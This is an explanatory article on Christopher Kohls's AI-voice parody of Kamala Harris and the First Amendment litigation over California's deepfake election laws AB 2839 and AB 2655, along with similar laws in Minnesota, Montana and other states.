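# Christopher Kohls on AI parody and political deepfake laws

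## The Harris parody video and the two California laws

Christopher Kohls is a conservative political commentator who posts online videos under the name "Mr Reagan". In July 2024 he posted a mock campaign advertisement in which a synthetic copy of Kamala Harris's voice ridicules her own run for president. That September California enacted two laws on deceptive election media, and Kohls sued the state the same day. His main public arguments against the laws are that satire needs no government label, that laws against deepfakes (media that digitally create or replace a real person's likeness or voice) scare people away from lawful political speech, and that requiring platforms to remove content is censorship.

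When he sued, Kohls had roughly 360,000 YouTube subscribers and 80,000 followers on X, according to figures from his complaint cited in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024). His videos often use edited or AI-generated sound and pictures to show politicians mocking their own candidacies. Judge John Mendez at first wrote only that Kohls considers the videos parody or satire, but by August 2025 he was calling Kohls and his fellow plaintiffs "parodists and humorists."

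### The video and its spread

Kohls posted the video to X and YouTube on 26 July 2024 under the title "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY". It runs 1 minute 53 seconds. He took most of the visuals from Harris's real campaign launch ad, kept the "Harris for President" branding, and replaced the narration with a cloned voice. The voice calls Harris "the ultimate diversity hire" and says she is running because Joe Biden "finally exposed his senility at the debate". Kohls also included genuine clips of Harris speaking. He told Scripps News, in *Man behind viral AI-generated Kamala Harris video*, that he had used AI for the voice and that the job took him around 12 hours, but he did not name the software.

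Most viewers did not see the version with "PARODY" in its title. Elon Musk, who owns X, shared the video the same day with the caption "This is amazing" and a laughing emoji. He did not repost Kohls's post, which would have included the original text. X counted 130 million views of Musk's copy within days, according to the Associated Press report *A parody ad shared by Elon Musk clones Kamala Harris' voice*, carried by ABC News; Kohls's complaint puts the figure at over 100 million. By late Sunday, 28 July, Musk had clarified that the video was satire and pinned Kohls's original to his profile. Some users had proposed a "community note", a correction written by X users, to mark Musk's post as manipulated, but none had appeared when the Associated Press reported. X's rules at the time barred synthetic media likely to deceive people and cause harm, but exempted satire that did not cause "significant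 confusion" about its authenticity.

It is uncertain whether the video fooled many people. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that most people would not believe the voice was Harris's, though hearing the words in what sounded like her voice made them more powerful. Rob Weissman of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for regulation of generative AI, was certain that most people would believe it. Both men were giving their impressions, and neither cited a test on viewers.

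California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded on X on 28 July: "Manipulating a voice in an 'ad' like this one should be illegal." He said he would sign a bill within weeks to make it so. On 17 September he signed two, AB 2839 and AB 2655. The Washington Times (2025) quotes his explanation that AI must not "undermine the public's trust through disinformation". Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute filed suit within hours and announced it the next day in *HLLI Sues California to Protect Free Speech Rights of "Mr Reagan"* (2024).

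### AB 2839: suits against people who distribute deceptive media

AB 2839 governs people who make and distribute election media. According to the digest in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (2024), a narrower state law already applied within 60 days of an election. It banned certain deceptive media of a candidate on the ballot unless the media carried a disclosure, and it allowed the candidate whose voice or likeness appeared to sue. AB 2839 doubled the period before the election, added subjects other than candidates, and gave many more people the right to sue.

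The new law forbids any person, committee or other entity to knowingly distribute, "with malice", an advertisement or other election communication that contains materially deceptive content. Such content is audio or visual media that someone has intentionally created or modified digitally, and that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record of what it shows. Minor edits, such as changing the brightness or removing background noise, do not count. "Election communication" covers almost any public message about a candidate, a ballot measure, voting or the count, including messages on the internet, so the law applies to unpaid YouTube videos as well as paid advertisements. "Malice" here means distributing the media while knowing that the deceptive content is false, or with reckless disregard for the truth, rather than ill will. Someone who clones a politician's voice to say new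 lines knows that the lines are invented, so this requirement seems to give parodists little protection.

The content must also show one of four subjects in a false light, with a likely harm attached:

- a candidate doing or saying something the candidate did not do or say, if this is "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects;
- an elections official, meaning someone who runs an election or counts the votes, if the depiction is reasonably likely to falsely undermine confidence in the outcome;
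- an elected official shown doing or saying something in connection with a California election, if either of those harms is reasonably likely;
- a voting machine, ballot, voting site or other election equipment, if the depiction is reasonably likely to falsely undermine confidence in the outcome.

The law counts anyone seeking a place on the California ballot for president or vice president as a candidate, so Harris falls in the first group. Kohls posted his video 102 days before the November election, within the law's 120-day window, but the law was not enacted until September.

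Any candidate or committee taking part in the election, any elections official and any "recipient", meaning anyone who has seen or heard the material, may sue without waiting for a state agency to act. They may seek an order to stop the distribution, damages, or both, and must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil suits. A plaintiff who wins an order also recovers attorney's fees. In a damages suit, the fees go to whichever side wins. The law does not make online platforms liable for what their users post, and it has exceptions for broadcasters and news publications, mostly on condition that they make clear the material is not authentic.

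Satire can fall outside AB 2839 in two ways. A spoof that no reasonable person would take for a real recording is not materially deceptive. A spoof that could pass for real is exempt as satire or parody only if it carries the words "This ____ has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody", with the blank filled by "image", "audio" or "video". In a video, the text must stay on screen throughout, be easy to read and be at least as large as the largest other text. The two sides disputed this size requirement in court. In a purely audio piece, a speaker must read the disclosure at the start, at the end and at least every two minutes. The word "PARODY" in the title of Kohls's video meets neither the wording nor the placement requirement. Anyone who removes a required disclosure, or knowingly republishes the content without it, also breaks the law, so a copy like Musk's could be a separate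 violation from the original.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 502 (Pellerin)* (2025) analyses a later bill, from the member who carried AB 2839, to narrow that law's prohibition.

### AB 2655: duties on large platforms

AB 2655 places its duty on platforms rather than speakers. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2655* (2024) covers public-facing websites and apps, including social media, video-sharing sites and search engines, that had at least a million California users in the previous 12 months. Its definition of materially deceptive content is nearly the same as the other law's, except that it expressly includes chatbot output and does not require intentional manipulation.

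A platform must give California residents an easy way to report content, and must respond to the person who made the report within 36 hours, describing what it has or has not done. It must remove the content within 72 hours of the report if the post falsely portrays a candidate, elections official or elected official in a way likely to cause the harm the law specifies, if it was posted during the removal period, and if the platform knows that the content qualifies or recklessly disregards that it does. The platform must also find and remove identical or substantially similar copies of anything it has removed. It must label other deceptive election content, and removable content posted outside the removal period, with the words "This ____ has been manipulated and is not authentic."

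Under AB 2655, any California resident can report a post to a platform, but only candidates and certain officials can sue. Candidates, elected officials and elections officials can sue after reporting a post if the platform doesn't answer in time or they disagree with the outcome. The Attorney General, district attorneys and city attorneys can sue without reporting the post first. The law provides no damages, so they can all seek only a court order requiring the platform to remove the post, label it or otherwise comply.

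AB 2655 exempts satire and parody without requiring a label or setting any other condition. Platforms still have to decide within three days which posts are satire.

The two laws apply for different periods. On election day, both stop covering depictions of candidates, but material about election officials and voting equipment stays covered for another 60 days, when disputes over the count are most likely.

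| Duty | Candidates and elected officials | Elections officials | Voting machines, ballots and sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2839: no distribution | 120 days before the election | 120 days before to 60 days after | 120 days before to 60 days after |
| AB 2655: removal | 120 days before, through election day | 120 days before to 60 days after | No removal duty |
| AB 2655: label | Six months before, through election day | Six months before to 60 days after | Six months before to 60 days after |

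### The legal terms

Kohls based his suit mainly on the First Amendment and the similar free speech clause in California's constitution. A plaintiff can challenge a law "facially," meaning as written and for everyone, or "as applied," meaning only in its effect on the plaintiff. Both kinds of challenge require standing, which means that the law has caused the plaintiff a real injury or threatens to.

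Courts apply strict scrutiny to most laws that single out speech by its subject or message. Such a law survives only if the state proves that it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. One alternative to restriction that courts weigh is counterspeech, which means answering false or offensive speech with more speech. Compelled speech is speech that the government forces someone to make, such as a required disclaimer. A chilling effect occurs when people withhold lawful speech because they fear lawsuits, penalties or removal. Kohls raised vagueness, a separate defect, under the Fourteenth Amendment. A law is unconstitutionally vague if it does not tell ordinary people what it forbids.

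Section 230 is a federal statute that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Under a principle called preemption, it overrides state laws that conflict with it.

### The California case to August 2025

The defendants are Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, and Shirley Weber, its Secretary of State. Most of the dates below come from the docket in Pollard's (2025) litigation database entry, *Kohls v. Bonta*.

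- 17 September 2024: Newsom signs both bills. AB 2839 takes effect at once, and Kohls sues.
- 30 September 2024: The Babylon Bee, a conservative Christian satire site, and Kelly Chang Rickert, a blogger, file their own suit. Mendez later merges it with Kohls's.
- 2 October 2024: Mendez grants a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stops enforcement while the case goes on. It covers all of AB 2839 except the disclosure rule for audio-only media. The full law has been in force for 15 days.
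- 14 and 27 November 2024: X Corp., the company behind X, and then the video platform Rumble file complaints against AB 2655. These suits, too, join Kohls's case in December.
- 15 November 2024: Mendez approves the first of several agreed stays on enforcing AB 2655, which is due to take effect on 1 January. From 2 January 2025 the stay covers the entire law.
- 5 August 2025: After a hearing, Mendez rules from the bench that Section 230 preempts AB 2655.
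- 20 August 2025: The final judgment on that law, Mendez (2025), in *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction*, bars the state from enforcing it against X Corp. and Rumble.
- 28 August 2025: The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025) extends the bar to other providers of interactive computer services, YouTube and Facebook among them. It lapses if an appeal overturns the judgment on AB 2655.
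- 29 August 2025: Mendez grants summary judgment, a decision without trial when the material facts are not in dispute, against AB 2839.

In that last decision, *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found the entire law unconstitutional, but its injunction against enforcement covered only Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert. California appealed in September.

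### Where Kohls's views are on record

Kohls has said little to the press, and his clearest statements date from the first days after the video spread. He told Scripps News that people who called the video deceptive were looking for a way to attack Musk, and added, "It's just a fun video. Leftists need to relax." He referred the Associated Press to a YouTube video of 29 July, in which he argued that the advertisement was obviously parody with or without a label. He made these quick replies to the controversy seven weeks before there was a law to object to.

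Kohls verified the complaint of 17 September 2024, which means he swore to its factual statements, such as those about his audience and how he made his videos. The oath does not make the complaint's legal argument testimony, and lawyers usually draft such documents. The main item from 2025 in his own name is a declaration that his side filed with the court on 7 March.

The rest is advocacy on his behalf. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment Against AB 2839* (2025) is a joint brief that presents the arguments of The Babylon Bee and Rickert as well as his, and lawyers wrote the 2026 appeal brief too. The press and web material is less precise and needs checking against the statutes. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), his lawyers' running account of the case, says that AB 2839 has no exception for satire and parody, but the statute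 exempts them if they are labeled. The page also says that the district court did not address AB 2655, but the docket records the 5 August ruling on that law.

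## The argument that satire needs no government label

According to ABC News, Kohls said in his YouTube reply that the mock Harris ad was obviously parody, with or without a label. He also told Scripps News that he had meant it to be humorous and had no sinister intent. He was defending one video and his reasons for making it, and was not yet arguing about what a government may require of satirists.

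In his complaint of 17 September, Kohls also argues that the disclaimer requirement compels speech, because adding the state's words changes the satirist's message. He further objects that the required disclaimer would not fit on the screen without obscuring the video. California could answer the objection about space by shrinking the label, but even a small label would require satirists to include a sentence they did not write.

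### Whether the parody was obvious

AB 2839 covered only media that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record. If the Harris video was as obviously a parody as Kohls said in July, the law did not cover it and he needed no label. His public claim is in tension with his lawsuit, in which his lawyers and those of his fellow plaintiffs had to argue that the law does cover satire like his.

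California also changed its position. When it opposed the injunction in 2024, the state wrote that a voter who came across the video could have concluded that it was real. By 2025 it was arguing that the plaintiffs' humorous media did not purport to be an authentic record and so fell outside the law. Mendez held the state to its earlier statement. In its August 2025 summary judgment ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California (2025) found that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' satirical videos for authentic ones, and that AB 2839 covered the videos.

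That finding is weaker than it may sound, because Mendez did not estimate how many viewers had made the mistake. He also read the statute as requiring only that content falsely appear authentic "in some respect", which a good voice clone does almost by definition. Still, Kohls won on the basis that his kind of parody is not obvious to everyone.

Rob Weissman of Public Citizen and the forensics expert Hany Farid disagreed about whether most people would believe the voice was Harris's. Weissman told the Associated Press that the quality "isn't great, but it's good enough", and that people would believe the video because it fed into themes already circulating about her. If he is right, a label would correct a mistake. Farid worried that the words are more powerful in Harris's voice even when listeners know it is fake. A label does little about that. He wanted the companies that make voice-cloning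 tools to do more to prevent harmful uses.

Farid's view seems more plausible for anyone who hears the whole ad, since no real candidate would say she doesn't know "the first thing about running the country". Weissman's view fits someone who scrolls past after hearing a few seconds of a convincing imitation of Harris's voice over footage from her real campaign launch.

### Fitting the label on the screen

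AB 2839's disclaimer for a video, "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody", is 64 characters long, counting spaces, and had to be at least as large as the largest other text. If the largest caption in a video fits 16 characters on a line, the disclaimer needs four lines throughout the video: "This video has", "been manipulated", "for purposes of" and "satire or parody".

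The result depends heavily on the assumed line length of 16. The table repeats the calculation for smaller type. The calculation also assumes a widescreen frame, letters that average half as wide as the type size, and ordinary line spacing.

| Characters per line in the largest text | Lines the disclaimer needs | Approximate share of the screen's height |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | All of it |
| 24 | 3 | 53% |
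| 32 | 2 | 27% |
| 64 | 1 | 7% |

Creators have some control over the burden, since halving the largest type cuts the label to about a quarter of its former height. But campaign ads often use large slogans, and a parodist who shrinks the slogan to fit a disclaimer no longer imitates the ad closely.

The mock-up in the complaint matches the top row. Citing the complaint in his 2024 order, Mendez wrote that the requirement "renders his video almost unviewable, obstructing the entirety of the frame." In 2025 he also compared the requirement with warnings that San Francisco wanted on drink advertisements. A federal appeals court had found a label covering 20% of an ad unduly burdensome. The court did not set a limit for all labels, but by that measure only the smallest type in the table would pass.

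### Keeping the label with the video

Kohls objects to the state choosing a label's wording, size and placement. He probably doesn't object to every label, since he put "PARODY" in the video's title himself. The video's success doesn't show that a label does no harm to a joke, because Musk shared the video without its title and most viewers saw no label.

Newsom's spokesman, Izzy Gardon, replied that a label on the video itself stays with it when people share it. That is a good answer in this case, because a title disappears when someone uploads the file again, whereas Musk would have had to crop or edit the video to remove text inside the picture. But it only supports putting some label inside the frame. The single word "PARODY" in a corner would have stayed with the video just as well as the eleven words in the largest type that AB 2839 required.

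Mendez preferred labels from other users. An expert for the plaintiffs had described X's community notes and its chatbot, Grok, as "scalable solutions" already in use. California's expert answered that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too quickly for governments to counteract. Mendez found that the state had no substantial evidence that less restrictive methods would fail.

Kohls's video doesn't fit that conclusion well. Musk's copy reached a huge audience without a community note, and he clarified it only about two days after sharing it. Musk and the press did provide counterspeech, but much of the audience had probably moved on by then.

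YouTube, where Kohls posts, told users in 2024 that they could be suspended if they did not disclose whether they had made videos with generative AI. His compelled speech argument does not apply to that rule because the First Amendment restrains governments, not companies.

### Whether viewers notice labels

Gardon's reply depends on people reading the label. But Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs the Center on Technology Policy at New York University, told NPR in July 2026 that research has shown voters typically don't notice disclaimer labels in ads (Jackson, 2026, *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it*). Brennen cited no studies or figures in the broadcast. He was talking about political ads in general, and his remark didn't address how a label affects the beliefs of viewers who notice it.

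Even so, his point is a problem for both sides. If viewers overlook ordinary disclaimers, a modest label will not protect many of them from deception, but it will not spoil the joke for them either. AB 2839's disclaimer was probably too big to miss, but a label that size would also have dominated the picture. A state that wants an effective but unobtrusive label would need evidence that some size achieves both, and nothing in Mendez's two rulings suggests that California offered any.

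Michigan offers weak evidence for the other side. Its law, which Public Citizen helped write, generally requires disclaimers on AI-generated political content. Jackson reports that people there mostly see over-the-top satire, such as a candidate for governor chasing Democrats with a tractor, rather than realistic fakes. Matthew Bierlein, a Republican state representative who co-sponsored the law, credits it with preventing something worse. He may be right, but Jackson found that the law had been used only once, when a state Senate candidate sued over a false portrayal. A fair test would also compare Michigan with some of the 20 states that have no such law.

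Brennen would prefer rules that don't depend on the technology used. He said that if deception is the concern, it should not matter whether someone used AI, Photoshop or an actor. Under such rules, satire would need a label only where it misleads people, which is closer to Kohls's position than to California's.

### The two rulings on California's disclaimer

Mendez ruled on the disclaimer twice, and was more critical of labels in 2025 than in 2024. In the injunction order of 2 October 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held that the rule diluted parodists' own message by forcing them to "speak a particular message" that they would not otherwise speak. California had asked for a more lenient test than strict scrutiny, but Mendez said the label would fail that test too, because at the required size it would often fill the screen and obscure the joke.

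But in the same order he listed AB 2839's labeling rules among the less restrictive alternatives to banning content, and wrote that such requirements, "if narrowly tailored enough, could pass constitutional muster." California therefore had some reason to think that a smaller label would be upheld.

The order left one disclosure rule in force, the rule for audio-only content, which neither side had explicitly raised. Mendez considered its spoken disclosures reasonable on their face and not unduly burdensome. The rule did not affect Kohls's videos, which are not audio-only. It is also unclear what effect the rule could have, because it set a condition for exemption from a ban that Mendez had just blocked.

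By August 2025 little of this opening remained. California again asked for a lower level of scrutiny, comparing the label to the disclosures that campaign finance laws require. Mendez replied that satirists work in a creative setting, where any compelled words intrude on the expression itself, and wrote that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke." He said strict scrutiny applies even when the state compels only a factual statement.

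Taken alone, that sentence would rule out every compulsory label on satire, but Mendez's reasoning was narrower. He relied on the label's size, the appeals court's 20% comparison and the rule that even an accurate disclosure fails if it imposes an undue burden. The sentence supplied the headline of Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They 'Kill the Joke'* (2025). Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute also stressed size. Their press release on the win, *Free Speech Victory*, objects to "oversized disclaimers" and attributes them to both AB 2839 and AB 2655, although AB 2655 exempted satire and put its labeling duty on platforms.

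The state then offered to give up the size rule and keep the rest of the disclaimer. This was the best chance for a ruling on whether a modest label on satire is constitutional, but Mendez decided the point on another ground. He reasoned that even without the size rule, the law would single out satire and parody for labels while requiring none on more harmful media intended to deceive. California had not shown a particular interest in labeling humor. He struck down the audio-only rule for similar reasons, because it belonged to the provisions on candidates who portray themselves.

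This reasoning holds only if the ban itself is gone. AB 2839 as enacted required no label on most deceptive election media that was not satire, because it banned that media outright. Once Mendez had found the ban unconstitutional, a label requirement for satire alone did look arbitrary. But he objected to labeling satire "rather than broadly requiring materially deceptive content to be labeled", which suggests that a general rule would avoid this defect. Such a rule would still have to survive strict scrutiny, which seems unlikely before the same judge given the line about killing the joke. The legislature could also have simply exempted satirists unconditionally, as the bill did until an amendment in August 2024.

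Supporters of disclosure rules think Mendez undervalued what voters gain from them. In a brief supporting California, the Campaign Legal Center (2025) argued that the public's interest in casting informed votes justifies both disclaimer requirements and a ban on fraudulent AI-generated election ads. That argument is stronger for paid campaign advertising, where voters are used to disclosures about who is speaking, than for a comedian's YouTube channel. When Mendez blocked AB 2839 in 2024, a separate California law still required candidates and political action committees to disclose their use of AI in ads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024).

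### Montana's disclaimer law

A 2026 dispute in Montana raised similar questions, and Kohls's lawyers again represented the challengers. The state's 2025 law covers AI-generated depictions of a candidate or party that are meant to damage the subject's reputation or otherwise mislead voters. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) explains that campaigns may not run such ads within 60 days of an election without a disclaimer. Unlike AB 2839, the law exempts "a deepfake that constitutes satire or parody" without requiring a label.

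The challengers were Dan Bartel, a former state legislator, and his political committee, Accountability in State Government. The committee had mailed AI-altered pictures of candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun pins, to symbolize legislation the candidates had supported. Another mailer showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a gas pump. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026) calls the law a "ban on political speech" and also objects to its "government-drafted disclaimers", a description closer to how the law works.

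Montana's election regulator, the Commissioner of Political Practices, investigated three complaints about the mailers. On the eve of the court hearing in August, he concluded that the mailers were satire and said he would dismiss all three complaints, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026). So the unconditional exemption protected the mailers, but only after an investigation and a lawsuit.

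Judge Susan Watters granted a preliminary injunction anyway on 16 September. According to *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, a page on the case from the litigation tracker AI Challenge Watch, she based her decision on content and viewpoint discrimination rather than on the burden of the label. Watters accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest but held that the law was not narrowly tailored to it. The viewpoint problem lies in the statute's wording, which requires a disclaimer on an AI-generated picture meant to damage a candidate but may not require one on a flattering picture. Mendez had found the same flaw in AB 2839, which penalized deceptive content likely to harm a candidate but not content likely to help one.

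The Montana injunction therefore gives limited support to the claim that satire needs no government label. A state could remove the viewpoint problem by requiring the same disclaimer on flattering and hostile deepfakes, and a court would still have to decide Kohls's compelled speech objection. The injunction also protects only Bartel and his committee.

The Babylon Bee, Kohls's co-plaintiff in California, has taken a harder line in other states. In January 2026 it won a ruling against Hawaii's disclaimer requirement for deceptive election deepfakes, as reported in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). In August it asked a federal court to block New Mexico's law, after posting a satirical AI-generated travel ad for the state without the required disclaimer. In its motion, The Babylon Bee (2026) said it "has not and will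 not" use New Mexico's disclaimers on that video or any other.

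## The argument that deepfake laws chill political speech

Kohls also argues that deepfake laws silence people who would rather delete a joke than defend it. The Babylon Bee, by contrast, can openly defy a disclaimer rule because it has lawyers and is willing to go to court. Kohls's argument appears mainly in his sworn complaints and his lawyers' briefs.

The number of people who can sue is central to the argument that deepfake laws chill political speech. AB 2839 lets every viewer sue, so a video as popular as the Harris parody could have millions of potential plaintiffs. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment Against AB 2839* points out that people who merely repost a video face the same suits as its creator.

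A plaintiff must show that the video was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or "electoral prospects", but not that it did. Satirists who mock a candidate often hope to turn voters against the candidate, so the more effective their satire is, the more likely the ban is to cover it. The malice requirement does little to stop such suits, because almost any parodist who clones a voice would meet it.

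Satirists can lose money even when they win in court. AB 2839 lets them recover attorney's fees if they defeat a claim for damages, but not if they defeat a request for an order to stop distribution. A plaintiff who wanted to burden a critic at little risk could ask only for the order.

Kohls, who makes money from his videos on YouTube and X, also fears for his income. In his sworn complaint against a similar Minnesota law, he said the law would "dissuade others from sharing his content and preclude him from earning a living", as quoted by the federal appeals judge Colloton (2026) in *Kohls v. Ellison*.

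### Who held back

Kohls himself doesn't seem to have held back much. During the 2024 election he posted six parody Harris ads with an AI-generated voice, a mock phone call between Harris and her running mate Tim Walz, and a video of Newsom defending California's efforts to censor satire. His lawyers told the court in 2025 that neither he nor The Babylon Bee intended to stop posting content that violates AB 2839.

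Rickert, the blogger who joined the case, is a better example of a chilling effect. According to the plaintiffs' brief, she found the Harris video through Newsom's post on the day he signed the law. She wanted to repost it and other Kohls videos about Harris, but held back because of AB 2839. After the injunction and the election, she reposted an altered video of Donald Trump and Barack Obama talking at Jimmy Carter's funeral.

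Rickert had an interest in the outcome, but her account is specific. It also fits the argument well, because someone who just shares a video probably has less reason than its creator to risk a lawsuit. The full law was in force for only 15 days, so there was little time for other examples to appear.

### California's defense of the law

California told the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California that AB 2839 restricted only knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm to elections. It relied on *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honors but left room to punish some lies that cause "legally cognizable harm". In 2025 the state also compared AB 2839 to defamation and fraud law, and stressed that the statute covered only media that pass for an authentic record. If the state is right, the law deters people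 from passing off fabrications as real without deterring honest satirists.

The state's best examples were very different from Kohls's video. Just before New Hampshire's 2024 presidential primary, a robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice urged Democrats not to vote. California's expert said that deepfakes can confuse people into not voting and wrongly undermine trust in election results.

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Judge Laura Provinzino observed that words that seem implausible in speech or writing may also become much more persuasive in a deepfake. The parties had cited a fake audio clip, released days before an election in Slovakia, in which a candidate appeared to say he had rigged the vote.

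In a brief supporting California, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, compared AB 2839 to laws against impersonating government officials and misappropriating a person's likeness. These laws seem more comparable to AB 2839 than defamation law does, because the wrong is faking someone's identity, whether or not that person's reputation suffers. But Mendez noted in his August 2025 ruling that EPIC had conceded that "AB 2839 sweeps more broadly" than those laws.

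### Why defamation and fraud did not fit

Mendez rejected the comparison with defamation because AB 2839 punished content that was merely "reasonably likely" to do harm, and because it protected a candidate's electoral prospects as well as reputation. He gave the most weight to the fact that AB 2839 let "almost anyone" sue and so act as a "censorship czar", whereas only people actually harmed by a statement can sue for defamation. He cited a 2014 case about an Ohio law on false campaign statements, in which the Supreme Court warned of a "real risk" of malicious complaints.

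Fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and suffered an injury, and AB 2839 required neither. California replied that falsehoods meant to manipulate voters cause harm the law can recognize. Mendez answered that under *Alvarez*, intent to deceive and manipulate is not enough.

The judge's 2024 reasoning was less convincing on this point. He wrote that even deliberate lies about the government are constitutionally protected, citing *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). But *Sullivan* also allows a public official to win damages for a defamatory statement that the speaker knew was false, and AB 2839's definition of malice closely follows that standard. The 2025 ruling is stronger because California borrowed defamation law's test for the speaker's state of mind but did not require an injury, as defamation law does.

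Mendez also found that AB 2839 discriminated by content, because it singled out speech about candidates and elections; by viewpoint, because it penalized only damaging deepfakes; and by speaker, because it gave candidates and broadcasters easier rules than other people. California had asked him to uphold the law if its constitutional uses outweighed its unconstitutional ones. He answered that a law is invalid in every use if it discriminates by viewpoint on its face.

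One could object to the viewpoint finding because defamation law also punishes only damaging falsehoods. But defamation law protects the person whom the statement harms, while California said it was protecting voters. A fake video that makes a candidate look heroic can deceive voters just as well as one that makes the candidate look corrupt, so it is hard to see why the state would exempt flattering fakes.

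### Counterspeech and narrower laws

Both sides agreed in 2025 that the ban had to pass strict scrutiny. Mendez accepted that political deepfakes threaten elections and that California has a compelling interest in regulating them. The law failed because the state had less restrictive options. Candidates could already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement. California could also have funded public education about AI, or passed a narrower law that:

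- covered only false speech that actually interferes with voters, coerces them or intimidates them;
- covered only provable falsehoods about when, where or how to vote; or
- let only candidates who had suffered actual harm sue.

The last of these would remove much of the threat that Kohls describes, because strangers could no longer sue.

Mendez's preferred remedy was counterspeech. In 2024 he quoted a classic Supreme Court opinion under which the remedy is more speech "if there be time to expose through discussion the falsehood". Kohls posted the Harris video in July, which left plenty of time to expose it before the election, but a fake confession released on the eve of a vote would leave very little.

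The narrower laws on Mendez's list would probably not cover that kind of fake either. A false confession to vote rigging need not misstate the voting rules or intimidate anyone, and a defamation suit would end long after the election. This gap seems to be the best argument for a deepfake ban, though it would support a ban covering the last few days of a campaign better than AB 2839's 120-day ban. A shorter ban would still single out speech by its content and face strict scrutiny.

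Under strict scrutiny, the state has to prove that the alternatives would fail. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), an account of the case by Kohls's lawyers, Minnesota's attorney general filed two expert declarations saying that free speech could not adequately counteract deepfakes. One, by Professor Jeff Hancock, included a ChatGPT-generated citation to a journal article that did not exist, and Judge Provinzino excluded the declaration. The mistake is embarrassing but has little bearing on whether counterspeech works.

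### Whether a satirist could tell what was illegal

Mendez did not rule on vagueness in 2024. In 2025 he held that AB 2839 was unconstitutionally vague because whether a video harms a candidate's prospects depends on who watches it. He gave the example of a satirical AI video in which a candidate calls for open borders. The video might please the candidate's base and alienate other voters, and nobody could reliably predict the net effect.

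When Newsom signed AB 2839, he announced that it made the Harris parody illegal. At the hearing, Mendez asked the state's lawyer whether the law covered the video, and the lawyer took no position. If the state's own lawyer would not say whether the law banned the best-known example, an ordinary satirist could hardly be expected to know. This uncertainty is probably the strongest support for the chilling argument, because people who can't tell what the law bans may avoid lawful speech as well.

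In the ruling, Mendez treated uncertainty over whether the law covered the Harris video as a sign of vagueness, yet he also held that the law did cover it. This suggests courts can apply at least the test of whether media looks authentic. The harm test is a bigger problem because courts have long experience judging harm to reputation but much less judging harm to "electoral prospects". Dropping that phrase would make the law clearer but would not fix its other defects.

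### The Minnesota case

Kohls did much worse in Minnesota. On 27 September 2024, he and Mary Franson, a Minnesota state representative, challenged a 2023 law that makes it a crime to distribute a deepfake shortly before an election. The law applies if the person depicted did not consent and the distributor intends to injure a candidate or influence the result. The maximum penalty is 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, rising to five years and $10,000 in aggravated cases. Since 2024, a candidate convicted under the law also forfeits the nomination or office.

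These penalties are more frightening than a civil suit, and the law has no satire exemption. The plaintiffs argued that it "criminalizes parody, satire, and core political criticism", as quoted in MediaPost's *Political Commentator, Lawmaker Press Challenge To Minnesota's 'Deep Fake' Ban*. But far fewer people can sue under it, since only prosecutors, the attorney general, the person depicted and a candidate injured by the deepfake can seek a court order.

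Provinzino refused a preliminary injunction on 10 January 2025 and held that Kohls lacked standing. Minnesota defines a deepfake as media "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it shows real speech or conduct. Kohls had put "PARODY" in his titles, and his videos carried a notice that sounds or visuals were edited or digitally generated. Provinzino concluded that no reasonable person would think the labeled videos were real, and that the law therefore did not threaten Kohls.

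The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, upheld her decision on 9 February 2026. Kohls argued that he also posted videos without parody labels, but Colloton found no evidence of this in the record. The California brief of March 2025 mentions one such video, a mock ad made up of Biden's gaffes. But the brief also notes that some of Kohls's videos contained no AI-generated content. If the mock ad was one of them, Minnesota's law might not cover it either.

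Colloton also rejected the claim that fear of the law would stop other people from sharing Kohls's work. Users had retweeted the Harris video more than 240,000 times, and Kohls offered no evidence that the law had deterred anyone or that he had lost income. The retweets do not rule out a chilling effect in Minnesota, since most of those users probably lived elsewhere. But Kohls had to show an injury, and he did not present anyone in Minnesota comparable to Rickert.

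Franson did have standing because she had shared Musk's copy of the Harris video without a parody label, and both courts thought a reasonable person could arguably believe that version. She lost because she had waited more than 16 months to seek an injunction against a law she had voted for.

California's law therefore covered the video and Minnesota's did not, at least when Kohls posted it. This is partly because "PARODY" in a title did not satisfy AB 2839. California did not dispute Kohls's standing in 2024, whereas Minnesota did.

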